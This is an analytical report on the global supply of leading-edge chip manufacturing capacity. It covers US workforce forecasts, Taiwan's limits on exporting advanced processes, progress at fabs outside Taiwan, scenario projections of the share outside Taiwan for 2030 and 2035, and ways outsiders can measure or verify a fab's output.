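The largest recent American forecast, published in July 2026, comes from the consultancy McKinsey, the SEMI Foundation and the National Network for Microelectronics Education (NNME). They compared the staff that more than $390 billion of announced projects would need with the expected supply of workers. Quinn, in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, gives these results for 2026 to 2030:

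| | Workers |
|---|---|
| Additional engineers needed | 104,000 |
| Additional technicians needed | 73,000 |
| Additional computer scientists needed | 12,000 |
| Total needed | 189,000 |
| Expected supply | About 62,000 |
| Shortfall | 127,000 to 157,000 |

The low end of the shortfall is the total minus the supply. The high end is 30,000 higher, close to the study's projection of 31,000 workers from programmes funded by the CHIPS Act. It may therefore be the shortfall if those programmes fail.

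The sponsors have an interest in a high estimate of the shortfall. The SEMI Foundation belongs to the chip industry's trade association and runs the NNME, a training network that depends on federal money. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reports an earlier forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which used census data to estimate supply and put the shortfall at 67,000 by 2030, or 58% of the new jobs. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau expected only 70,000 new jobs by 2032.

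The shortages employers have actually experienced are smaller. Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that American chipmakers were short about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), by the staffing firm AMTEC, reports that employment in chips and electronic components fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. This decline suggests that there is no severe general shortage, though employers may still lack particular specialists. In the McKinsey study, 73% of employers reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs.

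These forecasts also assume that announced fabs open on time and that too few people change careers. Arizona is projected to be short 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians by 2030. To close that gap, the state would have to attract about 5% of engineers and 2% of technicians from related industries such as aerospace, and higher pay could plausibly attract that many. Those recruits would still need a year or two of training, so firms would have to hire them well before production starts.

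Figures for other regions are rougher. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* puts the shortage by 2030 at over 100,000 engineers in Europe and over 200,000 in the Asia-Pacific region. In Japan, the electronics industry association JEITA has estimated that large chipmakers need to hire about 40,000 people over ten years, but this is a hiring figure, not a shortfall. In Taiwan, the job site 104 Job Bank has reported more than 20,000 chip industry vacancies a month in recent years. In September, TSMC and 13 other Taiwanese technology companies went to Silicon Valley to recruit for more than 1,000 jobs in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, others hold recruitment campaign in Silicon Valley* (2026).

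The US government has cut some public training programmes and continued others. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit set up to run chip research and training under the CHIPS Act. The National Network for Microelectronics Education continued, and opened its first four regional centres in May 2026. Each may receive up to $20 million over five years, according to TechEd Magazine. The total is $80 million at most, or about $630 for each worker in the low-end estimate of the shortfall. The Labor Department announced another $145 million for apprenticeships in January 2026, but that money also covers other industries.

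**AI and automation.** In the same McKinsey study, 77% of industry respondents named automation and AI among the technologies that would most affect their future staffing. TechEd Magazine describes growing demand for digital and analytical skills. Neither finding shows that a fab now needs fewer engineers.

### Taiwan's limit on exporting its newest process

Even if TSMC could staff a fab abroad for its newest process, Taiwan's government might not allow it. Officials describe the limit as "N-1" or "N-2", meaning that an overseas fab must be at least one or two generations behind the most advanced one in Taiwan.

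The policy has changed repeatedly. Taiwan previously required a gap of at least two generations, according to Taipei Times (2024). Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* reports that in early 2025, Economy Minister J.W. Kuo said using the 2 nm process in America was TSMC's own decision. In March, another minister confirmed N-1, a one-generation gap, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). Later in 2025, Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy science minister, described the rule as N-2, a two-generation gap.

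The law is looser than these formulas. Taiwan amended Article 22 of its Industrial Innovation Act in 2025 to let authorities attach conditions to foreign investments for reasons including national security and economic development. heise online's *Now official* describes the revision as general and attributes the "N minus 1" formula to the premier, who was explaining how the government meant to apply the revision. In July 2026 the Cabinet promised to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). N-2 is the most recent specific formula, but officials could change it without a new law.

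The rule is set in generations, but nobody has clearly defined a generation. Tom's Hardware estimates that N-2 could mean a lag of two to four years, depending on how generations are counted. Lin gave the example that if TSMC developed a 1.2 nm or 1.4 nm process, it could export its 1.6 nm one. The 1.4 nm process (A14) comes right after the 1.6 nm process (A16), so the gap between those two is only one step.

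TSMC's present schedule probably complies with the N-2 rule. If N2 reaches Phoenix in 2029, Taiwan should already be making both A16 and A14 in volume, which would put Phoenix two generations behind. A stricter official could count N2 and A16 as one generation, because Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026) quotes Wei as calling A14 the second generation of TSMC's newest transistor design. Phoenix would then be only one generation behind. The rule matters more for the fifth Arizona fab, which TSMC intends for something newer than A16. TSMC might not be allowed to make A14 there until Taiwan had two newer generations.

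Taiwan can enforce its policy by withholding approval for investment. Its economics ministry approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investment between 2020 and September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). That is about 17% of the $265 billion plan.

The policy also limits how independent an overseas site can become. TSMC plans a research and development centre in Arizona, but Taiwan's vice premier insists that the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen first in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Engineers in Phoenix can learn to run and improve an existing process without learning to develop its successor. If they lost contact with Taiwan, they might be able to continue making their current chips, but they would need a new research organisation to move to the next node. The United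 States could also draw on Intel, which develops its processes in Oregon. No Japanese firm has brought a 2 nm process into volume production, and Europe's main chip research centre, imec in Belgium, doesn't run a volume fab.

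## How far have other countries got, and what share could be spread by 2030 and 2035?

As of December 2026, Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona is the only high-volume fab outside Taiwan and South Korea that makes 2 nm-class chips. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, should follow in early 2027. Apart from TSMC's Arizona site, the other large projects either make older kinds of chips or have not started production, and Intel has cancelled one of them. The table gives planned capacity in wafer starts per month, and the production start date as first announced and as of now.

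| Fab | Process | Leading-edge? | Planned capacity | State money | Start: first plan → now | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | 18A | Yes | 40,000 | Part of a $7.86 billion award | 2024 → October 2025 | Intel; one unnamed firm |
| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | Probably 18A | Yes | Not published | Same award | 2024 → late 2028 | Not announced |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | 14A or newer | Yes | Not published | Same award | 2025 → 2030–31 | None committed |
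| Samsung Taylor, first fab | 2 nm class | Yes | 50,000 | Up to $4.745 billion, plus $250 million from Texas | 2024 → early 2027 | Tesla; reportedly Broadcom and Arm |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Yes | About 25,000 | About ¥2.9 trillion | 2027 → 2027 | No large buyer announced |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm class | Yes | Not published | Up to ¥732 billion | 2027 → 2028 | Not announced |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 28 to 12 nm | No | 55,000 | Up to ¥476 billion | 2024 → 2024 | Sony, Denso |
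| TSMC Dresden | 28 to 12 nm | No | 40,000 | €5 billion | 2027 → 2027 | Bosch, Infineon, NXP |
| Intel Magdeburg | 14A era | Yes | Not published | About €10 billion offered | 2027 → cancelled | None committed |
| SMIC and Huawei-linked fabs | 7 nm and 5 nm classes | No | Not published | National and city funds | — | Huawei and other Chinese firms |

### Intel in Arizona and Ohio

At full output, Intel's Fab 52 would process more wafers than TSMC's first two Arizona fabs combined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026). Intel is leaving part of that capacity unused until its yields match the industry's usual standard, which it expects to happen in early 2027.

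The fab mostly makes Intel's own processors. In November, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unnamed firm will use 18A-P, an improved version. A new chip design usually takes a year or two to reach volume production, so Intel may not make many wafers for this customer before 2028.

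A fab's building can be finished long before the fab produces chips. Intel completed the building for Fab 62, its second new fab in Arizona, well before it began installing machines in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel is aiming for mass production there by late 2028, four years after the original date.

Ohio is further behind. Intel broke ground there in 2022 on a $28 billion first phase and planned to make chips in 2025. In February 2025 it moved the first fab's opening to 2030 or 2031 and the second's to 2032. The reasons included financial concerns and the departure of Intel's chief executive, according to Fortune (2025). In its *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025), Intel told employees that the basement level was complete. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31*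 reports that workers had installed a major structural truss by October 2026.

*Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that Intel adjusts the Ohio schedule to customer demand. The site is meant for 14A, Intel's next process, and Intel has warned investors that it may pause or drop 14A if it finds no large outside customer. The Ohio dates therefore depend on sales that Intel has not yet made.

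### Samsung in Texas

Samsung announced its Taylor fab in November 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. It finished the shell around the start of 2025 but delayed installing the machines because it had no large customer and had not decided which process to use, according to Tom's Hardware. Reports at the time also blamed poor yields, according to the site's article *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. As the project shrank, the US government cut its planned grant from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion.

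Tesla changed the project's prospects in 2025 by signing a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033. Samsung then began installing machines. It plans to start the fab by the end of 2026 and reach full-scale production in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*. It aims to begin mass production at a second Taylor fab in 2030.

The Tesla contract would fill only part of the first fab. Spread over eight years, $16.5 billion is about $2.1 billion a year. At an illustrative $20,000 per wafer, that would pay for about 8,600 wafers a month, or 17% of the planned 50,000. Larger Tesla orders or other customers would have to fill the rest. TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm* (2026) cites a Korean report that customers have already reserved all the capacity.

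Reserved capacity becomes chips only if the yield is high enough. Samsung has not published a yield figure for its 2 nm process, but *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that the market assumes it has passed 60%. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from a Samsung engineer who wrote that the fab would make Tesla's AI5 on the 2 nm process, a generation earlier than outsiders had expected.

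### Japan and Europe

Rapidus still aims to start volume production in 2027, with planned capacity of about 25,000 wafers a month, according to press reports. Japan's government plans to put in about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) in total by early 2028. That is about $760,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity, compared with about $95,000 from the federal grant for Samsung's Taylor plant. The comparison makes Taylor look better than it should, because Samsung brings its own process, while Japan is also paying to create a company and develop a process.

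TSMC's first Kumamoto fab makes older chips for buyers such as Sony and Denso, which also own part of it. TSMC planned to make 7 nm-class chips at the second fab, then switched to the more advanced 3 nm class, but Tom's Hardware lists that fab's construction as stalled. If work had resumed in mid-2026 and taken as long as it did on the first fab, production would start in early 2029, so the 2028 target looks optimistic. By then, the 3 nm class will probably no longer count as leading-edge.

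TSMC owns 70% of a joint venture in Dresden, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. The venture began building its fab in August 2024 and plans to start production by the end of 2027. The fab will make chips of 12 nm and above for carmakers and industrial firms, so it won't add to Europe's supply of AI accelerators.

Intel planned to build a leading-edge fab in Magdeburg, Germany. The German government offered about €10 billion towards the €30 billion cost, but Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, saying it lacked committed demand. Intel's fab in Ireland remains the only one in Europe with EUV scanners in production.

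The European Union wants to produce 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%. In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) take the loss of the Magdeburg plant and of a second German plant, for power chips, as signs that subsidies alone are not enough.

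### China's fabs and its EUV effort

SMIC's most advanced chips are still behind the leading edge. In late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process. It found that the process improved on SMIC's 7 nm one but packed transistors less densely than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, which date from 2020.

SMIC can keep shrinking its chips without EUV, but its yield and wafer output will fall as it does. Suppose TSMC prints 14 layers with one EUV exposure each, and SMIC needs three exposures per layer with older scanners. Each SMIC wafer then goes through 28 extra exposures. If each extra exposure ruins 1% of the dies, only about 75% of the dies that would otherwise work survive. The extra exposures also tie up scanners and etching machines, so the same cleanroom makes fewer wafers.

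Huawei also supports a group of fabs in Shenzhen, according to press reports. One would make 7 nm-class processors for Huawei's phones and AI accelerators, while a related company, SwaySure, makes memory. Neither SMIC nor these firms publish their advanced capacity, but most outside estimates put it in the tens of thousands of wafers a month. Money is not the main obstacle, since China's third national chip fund alone raised ¥344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024.

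A Chinese EUV scanner would remove the biggest technical limit. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that a team including former ASML engineers had completed early that year. It generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers sold the first chips made with EUV 18 years later, in 2019. China's engineers can learn from a design that works, so they will probably need less time. They would still have to build scanners in quantity. By the earlier estimate, an ASML scanner can process about 4,400 wafers a month. If a Chinese model ran half as fast and was available half as often, ten would support only 11,000 wafers a month.

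### Why some projects moved and others stalled

Most of the projects that kept going had a buyer before the owner installed the machines. Sony and Denso invested in the first Kumamoto fab, and the Dresden venture's main customers own 30% of it. Intel had its own processors to make at Fab 52. The Taylor fab had no machines until Tesla signed, the Ohio project still has no customers, and the Magdeburg project never got any.

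The size of the subsidy explains much less. Germany offered about a third of Magdeburg's cost. The American grant to Samsung is about 13% of the $37 billion or more that NIST lists for the company's Texas projects, and its Taylor fab is close to opening. Samsung can also claim American tax credits, but those were already available in 2024, when the project was stuck.

Whether a fab has customers depends partly on its process. A firm with a reliable process finds buyers easily, while Samsung and Intel lost buyers because of poor yields or delays. The Kumamoto and Dresden fabs use processes that TSMC had already run for years. A government could promise to buy chips from a new fab, but it would still be taking the risk that the process is unreliable.

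Waiting for customers before building can also leave a chipmaker short of capacity. Nine months after Intel cancelled its Magdeburg project, its finance chief described "unprecedented demand for silicon". In April 2026, Intel paid $14.2 billion to buy back a share of its Irish fab that it had sold for $11.2 billion two years earlier. Intel could buy back the Irish output, but a new fab in Germany would have taken at least three years.

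### Why Taiwan's growth holds the foreign share down

Let H be capacity in Taiwan and F capacity elsewhere. The share abroad is s = F/(F + H), so

F = sH/(1 − s)

With Taiwan at 200,000 wafers a month, other countries need about 86,000 for a 30% share of the total, or 200,000 for a 50% share. Each time Taiwan adds 100 wafers a month, they have to add 43 to stay at 30%, or 100 to stay at 50%.

In TSMC's only public statement about its own share, chief executive C.C. Wei said in 2025 that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be in Arizona "after completion". He gave no date. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* describes this as 30% of output, but Wei was talking about capacity. Keller's *Proliferating AI Advancements* repeats the figure for TSMC's North American business and ties it to the $165 billion plan, which had six fabs.

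Four of those six fabs would run 2 nm or newer processes. TSMC wanted the whole site to reach at least 100,000 wafers a month. If the first two fabs account for 40,000, the other four would account for 60,000. That would be 30% of the site's and Taiwan's combined capacity for 2 nm and newer processes only if Taiwan could make 140,000 such wafers a month.

Taiwan will probably pass that level in 2027, about two years before Phoenix makes its first N2 chips. TSMC plans to increase its N2 and A16 capacity, estimated at 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, by 70% a year through 2028. Nearly all of that growth would be in Taiwan.

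| Taiwan's capacity at 2 nm and beyond | Needed in Arizona for 30% | Average for each of four fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 153,000 (end of 2027) | 66,000 | 16,000 |
| 260,000 (end of 2028) | 111,000 | 28,000 |
| 400,000 (some time in the 2030s) | 171,000 | 43,000 |

TSMC could still reach 30% by building large fabs or more of them, and the July 2026 plan adds at least four plants. But if capacity in Taiwan keeps growing quickly, the extra $100 billion may only keep the original share achievable.

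### A projection for 2030 and 2035

The projection below covers year-end capacity to make logic chips of the 2 nm class and newer, wherever the fab is and whoever owns it, so it leaves out the 3 nm fabs in Phoenix, Kumamoto and Ireland. It counts Intel's 18A as 2 nm class, which is generous because 18A packs transistors less densely than TSMC's N2.

The low, central and high cases refer to the share of capacity outside Taiwan. In all three, Taiwan's capacity reaches 260,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028. After that it grows by 15% a year in the low case, 10% in the central case and 3% in the high case.

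The figures for other countries start from the plans above:

- **TSMC Arizona.** N2 starts in 2029 or 2030. The central case has one fab of 30,000 wafers a month by 2030 and four by 2035.
- **Intel.** Fab 52 is full in every case. The central case assumes that Fab 62 is half full in 2030 and that Ohio adds 20,000 by 2035.
- **Samsung.** The first Taylor fab is half full in 2030 in the low case and full in the central case. Capacity in South Korea grows from about 20,000, a press estimate for late 2026.
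- **Rapidus.** It fails in the low case and reaches its planned 25,000 by 2035 in the central case.
- **Terafab.** It makes nothing in volume except in the high case.

| Thousand wafers a month | 2030 low | 2030 central | 2030 high | 2035 low | 2035 central | 2035 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 345 | 315 | 275 | 690 | 505 | 320 |
| TSMC Arizona | 10 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| Intel, United States | 40 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
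| Samsung, Texas | 25 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Rapidus, Japan | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Terafab, Texas | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Total outside Taiwan | 95 | 180 | 320 | 200 | 370 | 730 |
| **Share outside Taiwan** | **22%** | **36%** | **54%** | **22%** | **42%** | **70%** |

In the low case, capacity outside Taiwan doubles between 2030 and 2035 but stays at 22% of the total, because Taiwan's capacity doubles too. Several new fabs could therefore open in other countries in those years without reducing the world's dependence on Taiwan.

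On the same measure, the share outside Taiwan is already about 40% in 2026. Intel has 40,000 wafers a month and Samsung about 20,000, compared with TSMC's 90,000. This overstates other countries' progress, because TSMC has only been making N2 for a year and the count includes all of Intel's Fab 52, some of which is idle. Taiwan's lead is also much larger in the 3 nm class. In the central case, the share outside Taiwan therefore falls slightly by 2030 before it recovers, although more of it would be open to external customers.

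The United States has most of the capacity outside Taiwan, with 28% of the world total in 2030 and 34% in 2035 in the central case. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2024 that the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nm by 2032, and Taiwan 47%. Their forecast also covers older processes, and they made it before Intel cancelled its Magdeburg project.

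In the central case, Arizona has 9% of TSMC's 2 nm and newer capacity in 2030 and 19% in 2035. Its share passes 30% by 2035 only in the high case. With two more fabs of 30,000, the central figure for 2035 would be 26%.

The share abroad in 2035 depends as much on Taiwan's growth as on any foreign programme. If Taiwan grew by 15% a year after 2028 instead of 10%, with everything else in the central case unchanged, the share would be 35%. At 3% growth, it would be 54%. Removing Intel from the central case would also lower the share to 35%.

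The high case requires nearly every foreign project to succeed. It also requires either Taiwan to run short of power or land, or customers to insist on second sources. Finally, Terafab would have to produce 150,000 logic wafers a month by 2035. That is about half its informal goal of more than 300,000 some time after 2032, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Musk has put "big error bars" on the 2028 target for volume production, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

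HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a report from a small Hungarian trade site, says Terafab will license Intel's 14A process and run the fab itself. Terafab was also discussing help from TSMC with building and maintenance, in return for capacity at the site. But Intel doesn't plan high-volume production of 14A until 2029, so to meet its 2028 date, Terafab, a newcomer, would have to run the process in volume before Intel does.

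An outcome near the central case is more likely than either extreme, because each extreme would require several companies to all fail or all succeed. The central case would need about 78 more EUV scanners by 2030, which ASML could supply over four years even with heavy demand from memory makers. China adds little on this measure. Even 20 Chinese scanners, each a quarter as productive as ASML's, would support 22,000 wafers a month, about 2.5% of the central total for 2035.

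### What could each region make if Taiwan were cut off?

A government cannot tell from a share of wafers how many finished accelerators it could get in a crisis. Suppose that in 2030 a blockade stops all goods and engineers from leaving Taiwan, while trade between other countries continues. The table gives a rough judgement for each production step, using the central case.

| Step | United States | South Korea | Japan | Europe | China |
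|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the next process | Yes, at Intel | Yes, at Samsung | Unproven | No | Yes, but without proven EUV |
| Make 2 nm-class wafers | Yes | Yes | On a small scale | No | No |
| Make HBM | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Early stage |
| Do advanced packaging | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Assemble AI servers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Intel and Samsung could keep processing wafers, since their processes and engineers come from the United States and South Korea. TSMC's Arizona fabs could probably finish the wafers already in progress and keep making existing products for some time. New products would be harder, because TSMC makes its advanced masks mainly in Taiwan. Intel makes masks in the United States, but for its own processes.

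A chip designed for TSMC has to be reworked before Intel or Samsung can make it, because each foundry has different transistors, wiring and design rules. This can take a year or more. Tesla has avoided the delay by preparing slightly different versions of its AI5 chip for TSMC and Samsung, but few other firms have paid for two versions of the same advanced chip. Much of the capacity outside Taiwan, which totals 180,000 wafers a month, would therefore be of no use to TSMC's other customers in the first year of a blockade.

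The United States would still depend on South Korea for most high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package memory dies made in Korea but won't make them. Micron can supply some HBM from Japan and the United States. South Korea is the best placed of the five for memory and wafers combined, although the same conflict might also disrupt its shipping.

Packaging would probably limit American output most. Suppose TSMC's Arizona site makes 30,000 wafers of large accelerator dies a month. At 29 working dies per wafer, the figure from the earlier yield example, that is 870,000 dies, enough for 435,000 accelerators with two dies each. If one packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators, packaging them all would take 29,000 packaging wafers a month. A packaging plant with capacity for 10,000 could finish only 150,000 accelerators, about a third of the total, and adding logic fabs would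 not raise that number.

Intel offers another way to package chips. Its New Mexico plant is the only American site that uses its die-stacking method at high volume, and a separate Intel method, EMIB, joins dies side by side. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports an expanded deal with Microsoft that uses EMIB. But Intel has outsourced some EMIB work to a plant in South Korea, and customers would have to redesign packages they had planned for CoWoS.

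China would lose the least in a blockade, because export controls have already cut its AI chip designers off from TSMC's advanced processes. SMIC could keep making 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class chips as long as its foreign machines kept working. China's supply chain would then be less advanced than that of the United States, but China would need to change less of it in the first months.

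## How can an outsider measure what a fab can produce?

An outsider checking on a fab may want to test four claims: that it has a stated capacity at a stated node, that it made a stated number of chips, that a particular chip came from it, and that nobody is making undeclared chips elsewhere. Measuring the fab can settle only the claims about capacity and output. Tracing a chip requires evidence from the chip and its paperwork, and ruling out undeclared production requires searching other sites.

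| Claim | Who needs it checked | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The fab has this capacity at this node | Subsidy office, customs, buyer, treaty partner | Grant payments, tariff quotas, whether a second source is real, how many chips a country could make |
| The fab made this many chips | Treaty partner, subsidy office | Whether a chip registry is complete, whether a fab has met a production target |
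| This chip came from this fab | Customs, buyer | The duty owed, whether the part is genuine |
| Nobody makes undeclared chips elsewhere | Treaty partner | Whether the declared total is the real total |

A treaty partner needs a far more precise estimate of a fab's output than a buyer looking for a second source, who can tolerate an error of 20% and hold back an order until the fab answers questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating AI chips at a starting point, for instance by monitoring fabs, and then keeping them under watch. Inspectors who missed a chip at the fab might never find it. At a fab that makes 360,000 accelerator dies a month, an error of 1% comes to 43,200 dies a year.

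### From wafers to working chips

Suppose a company has announced a fab for 50,000 wafer starts per month, installed machines for 30,000 and received customers' approval for 20,000. If orders are weak, it may start only 15,000 wafers this month. A news report could give any of these numbers as the fab's capacity.

In 2023, the US Commerce Department was writing limits on what subsidised firms may build in China and other "countries of concern". Chipmakers warned that a fab's output can fall well short of its designed capacity while it ramps up or when demand is low, according to the Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023).

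Capacity also depends on what the fab is making, because the same EUV scanners can handle fewer wafers when each wafer needs more exposures. A capacity figure therefore means little without the node it applies to. An outsider can check a chip's node by cutting the chip open and measuring its transistors and wiring, as TechInsights does. If the chip is known to come from a particular fab, this shows that the fab can make chips at that node, but not how many.

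The number of working dies is

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

A wafer holds about 60 large dies of 850 mm² each, so 10,000 finished wafers give a fab 360,000 good dies at a yield of 60% and 480,000 at 80%.

Anyone with a finished chip can measure the die and work out how many fit on a wafer. The number of wafers and the yield are harder to find. If an analyst knows the wafer count to within 20%, and knows only that the yield is between 60% and 80%, output could be anywhere from 288,000 to 576,000 working chips.

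Timing adds another error during a ramp, because the fab started today's finished wafers perhaps three months ago. If starts are growing by 10% a month, an analyst who uses this month's starts will overestimate this month's output by a third.

A dishonest producer can also hide chips by understating its yield. A fab with a real yield of 80% could report 60%, declare 360,000 good dies and keep the other 120,000, enough for 60,000 two-die accelerators. Its wafer records would still be accurate. To catch this, an inspector would need the test results for each wafer or the rejected dies themselves. Even then, rejection is partly a commercial decision, because a die that fails as an expensive product may pass as a cheaper one with the bad parts switched off.

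### Evidence from outside the fab

Finding a large fab is fairly easy. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, and a large fab can draw ten times that. Satellite images show when construction began, how big the building is, and whether it has a substation, cooling towers and gas tanks, but they cannot show which machines are inside. Images of Samsung's Taylor fab in early 2025 would have shown a finished shell, but the company had put off installing the machines.

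Images can sometimes reveal how buildings are connected. In 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed to a bridge between two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, one under strict American export controls and the other not. If wafers can cross the bridge, machines sold to the less restricted building can help make advanced chips.

An outsider can make a first estimate of a fab's capacity from the area of its cleanroom. TSMC said in 2018 that the first three phases of its Tainan complex would have 160,000 m² of cleanroom and make over a million wafers a year, or about half a wafer per month for each square metre. At that ratio, a 40,000 m² cleanroom would support about 20,000 wafers a month. But newer nodes need more machines per wafer, and an analyst who can measure only the roof must guess how much of the building is cleanroom and on how many floors. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor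 of two, and it is an upper limit because part of the cleanroom may be empty.

Electricity and water use show whether a fab is running, but they are poor measures of how much it makes, because pumps and air filters run whether or not the machines are busy. If a fab draws 100 megawatts at full output and 60 of those go to such fixed uses, halving output cuts the draw only to 80 megawatts. An analyst who assumed power use was proportional to output would then estimate production at 80% of its full level instead of 50%.

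Recycling causes a similar problem with water. At the 2,200 gallons per wafer cited earlier, a fab that takes in 2.5 million gallons a day would make about 34,000 wafers a month if it recycled nothing and 68,000 if half the water it used were recycled. Changes in power and water use over time are more informative than their levels. A steady rise in both at a site with no new building suggests that its owner is installing machines or starting more wafers.

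### Machines, accounts and materials

A list of a fab's machines is better evidence, because every wafer has to pass through them. The scanner formula given earlier converts a count of EUV scanners into a capacity range, but the high end is about three times the low end. ASML installs and services its EUV scanners, so its records would be the best single check on how many a fab has.

Customs data cover more kinds of machine but in less detail. China's figures show imports of 16 lithography machines from the Netherlands in November 2023, worth about $763 million, more than ten times the value a year earlier. Chinese firms were buying ahead of Dutch export limits that took effect in January 2024. The data don't show which fab got the machines or whether they went straight into storage, and they leave out machines made in China.

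Company filings are the most reliable source for totals, since a listed company can face penalties for false statements and auditors check its revenue. But a company chooses much of the detail it discloses. SMIC reported capacity at the end of 2024 equivalent to 947,600 of the older 200 mm wafers a month, or about 421,000 300 mm wafers. It stopped publishing revenue by node in 2022, so readers can't tell from the total how much of that capacity can make advanced chips. TSMC still publishes revenue by node, and an analyst can divide that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate how many wafers it sold. If the price estimate is 20% too low, the wafer estimate will be 25% too high.

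A fab has to buy a blank for every wafer it starts, so an outsider can estimate its production from suppliers' records, which the fab doesn't control. If a fab buys 12,000 blanks a month and uses between 10% and 30% of them for tests, it starts between 8,400 and 10,800 production wafers a month. This range is narrower than estimates based on buildings or power use, but it requires access to every supplier's records, and a fab can distort it by stockpiling blanks or buying some through another company.

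Industry databases combine all of these sources with interviews and guesswork. The OECD compared two databases with Samsung's website, which listed eleven logic nodes from 3 to 180 nm. One database listed five nodes and the other eight, and only 3 nm and 28 nm appeared in all three lists. One database records a single node per fab, often the most advanced it can make. A fab that runs mostly 40 nm wafers and a few at 28 nm can therefore count entirely as 28 nm, so the data tend to overstate capacity at the newest nodes.

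An on-site audit is the most accurate method. Auditors can count machines, read the software logs that record each batch at each step, and compare the number of wafers started with the number finished, scrapped and still in progress. With full access for several months, they could probably count wafers to within 1% or 2%. A one-day visit is much less informative, because the owner can choose what is running that day. Owners also have good commercial reasons to limit what visitors see, such as protecting trade secrets, and inspectors under a treaty would face the same problem.

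### How estimates of Chinese fabs turned out

Chinese fabs are the hardest test for these methods, because their owners have reasons to exaggerate to investors and to keep quiet about work that could bring sanctions. In the best-known cases, untested firms fell short of their plans, and outsiders underestimated companies that already made chips.

HSMC, a start-up in Wuhan, announced a project worth about ¥128 billion (nearly $20 billion) to make 14 nm and later 7 nm chips. It put up buildings and received an ASML scanner, which it used as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out, the local government took the company over in 2020, and HSMC never made a chip for sale. An analyst relying on announcements, satellite images and import records would have seen signs of a real fab at every step.

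In September 2023, soon after Huawei released a phone with a processor made on SMIC's 7 nm-class process, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". Market researchers later put Huawei's phone shipments in China at more than 45 million in 2024. A wafer holds about 600 of these processor dies. If 30 million of the phones used SMIC's advanced processors, then at an assumed yield of 50%, SMIC would have needed about 100,000 wafers that year, or some 8,300 a month. That would be volume production, though small by TSMC's standards.

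Analysts made a similar mistake about YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. After the United States cut it off from American machines in late 2022, TrendForce forecast that YMTC's output would shrink in 2023 and that it might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. Instead, YMTC released more advanced chips and later planned a third fab. TrendForce had given too little weight to the machines YMTC already owned and to Chinese replacements.

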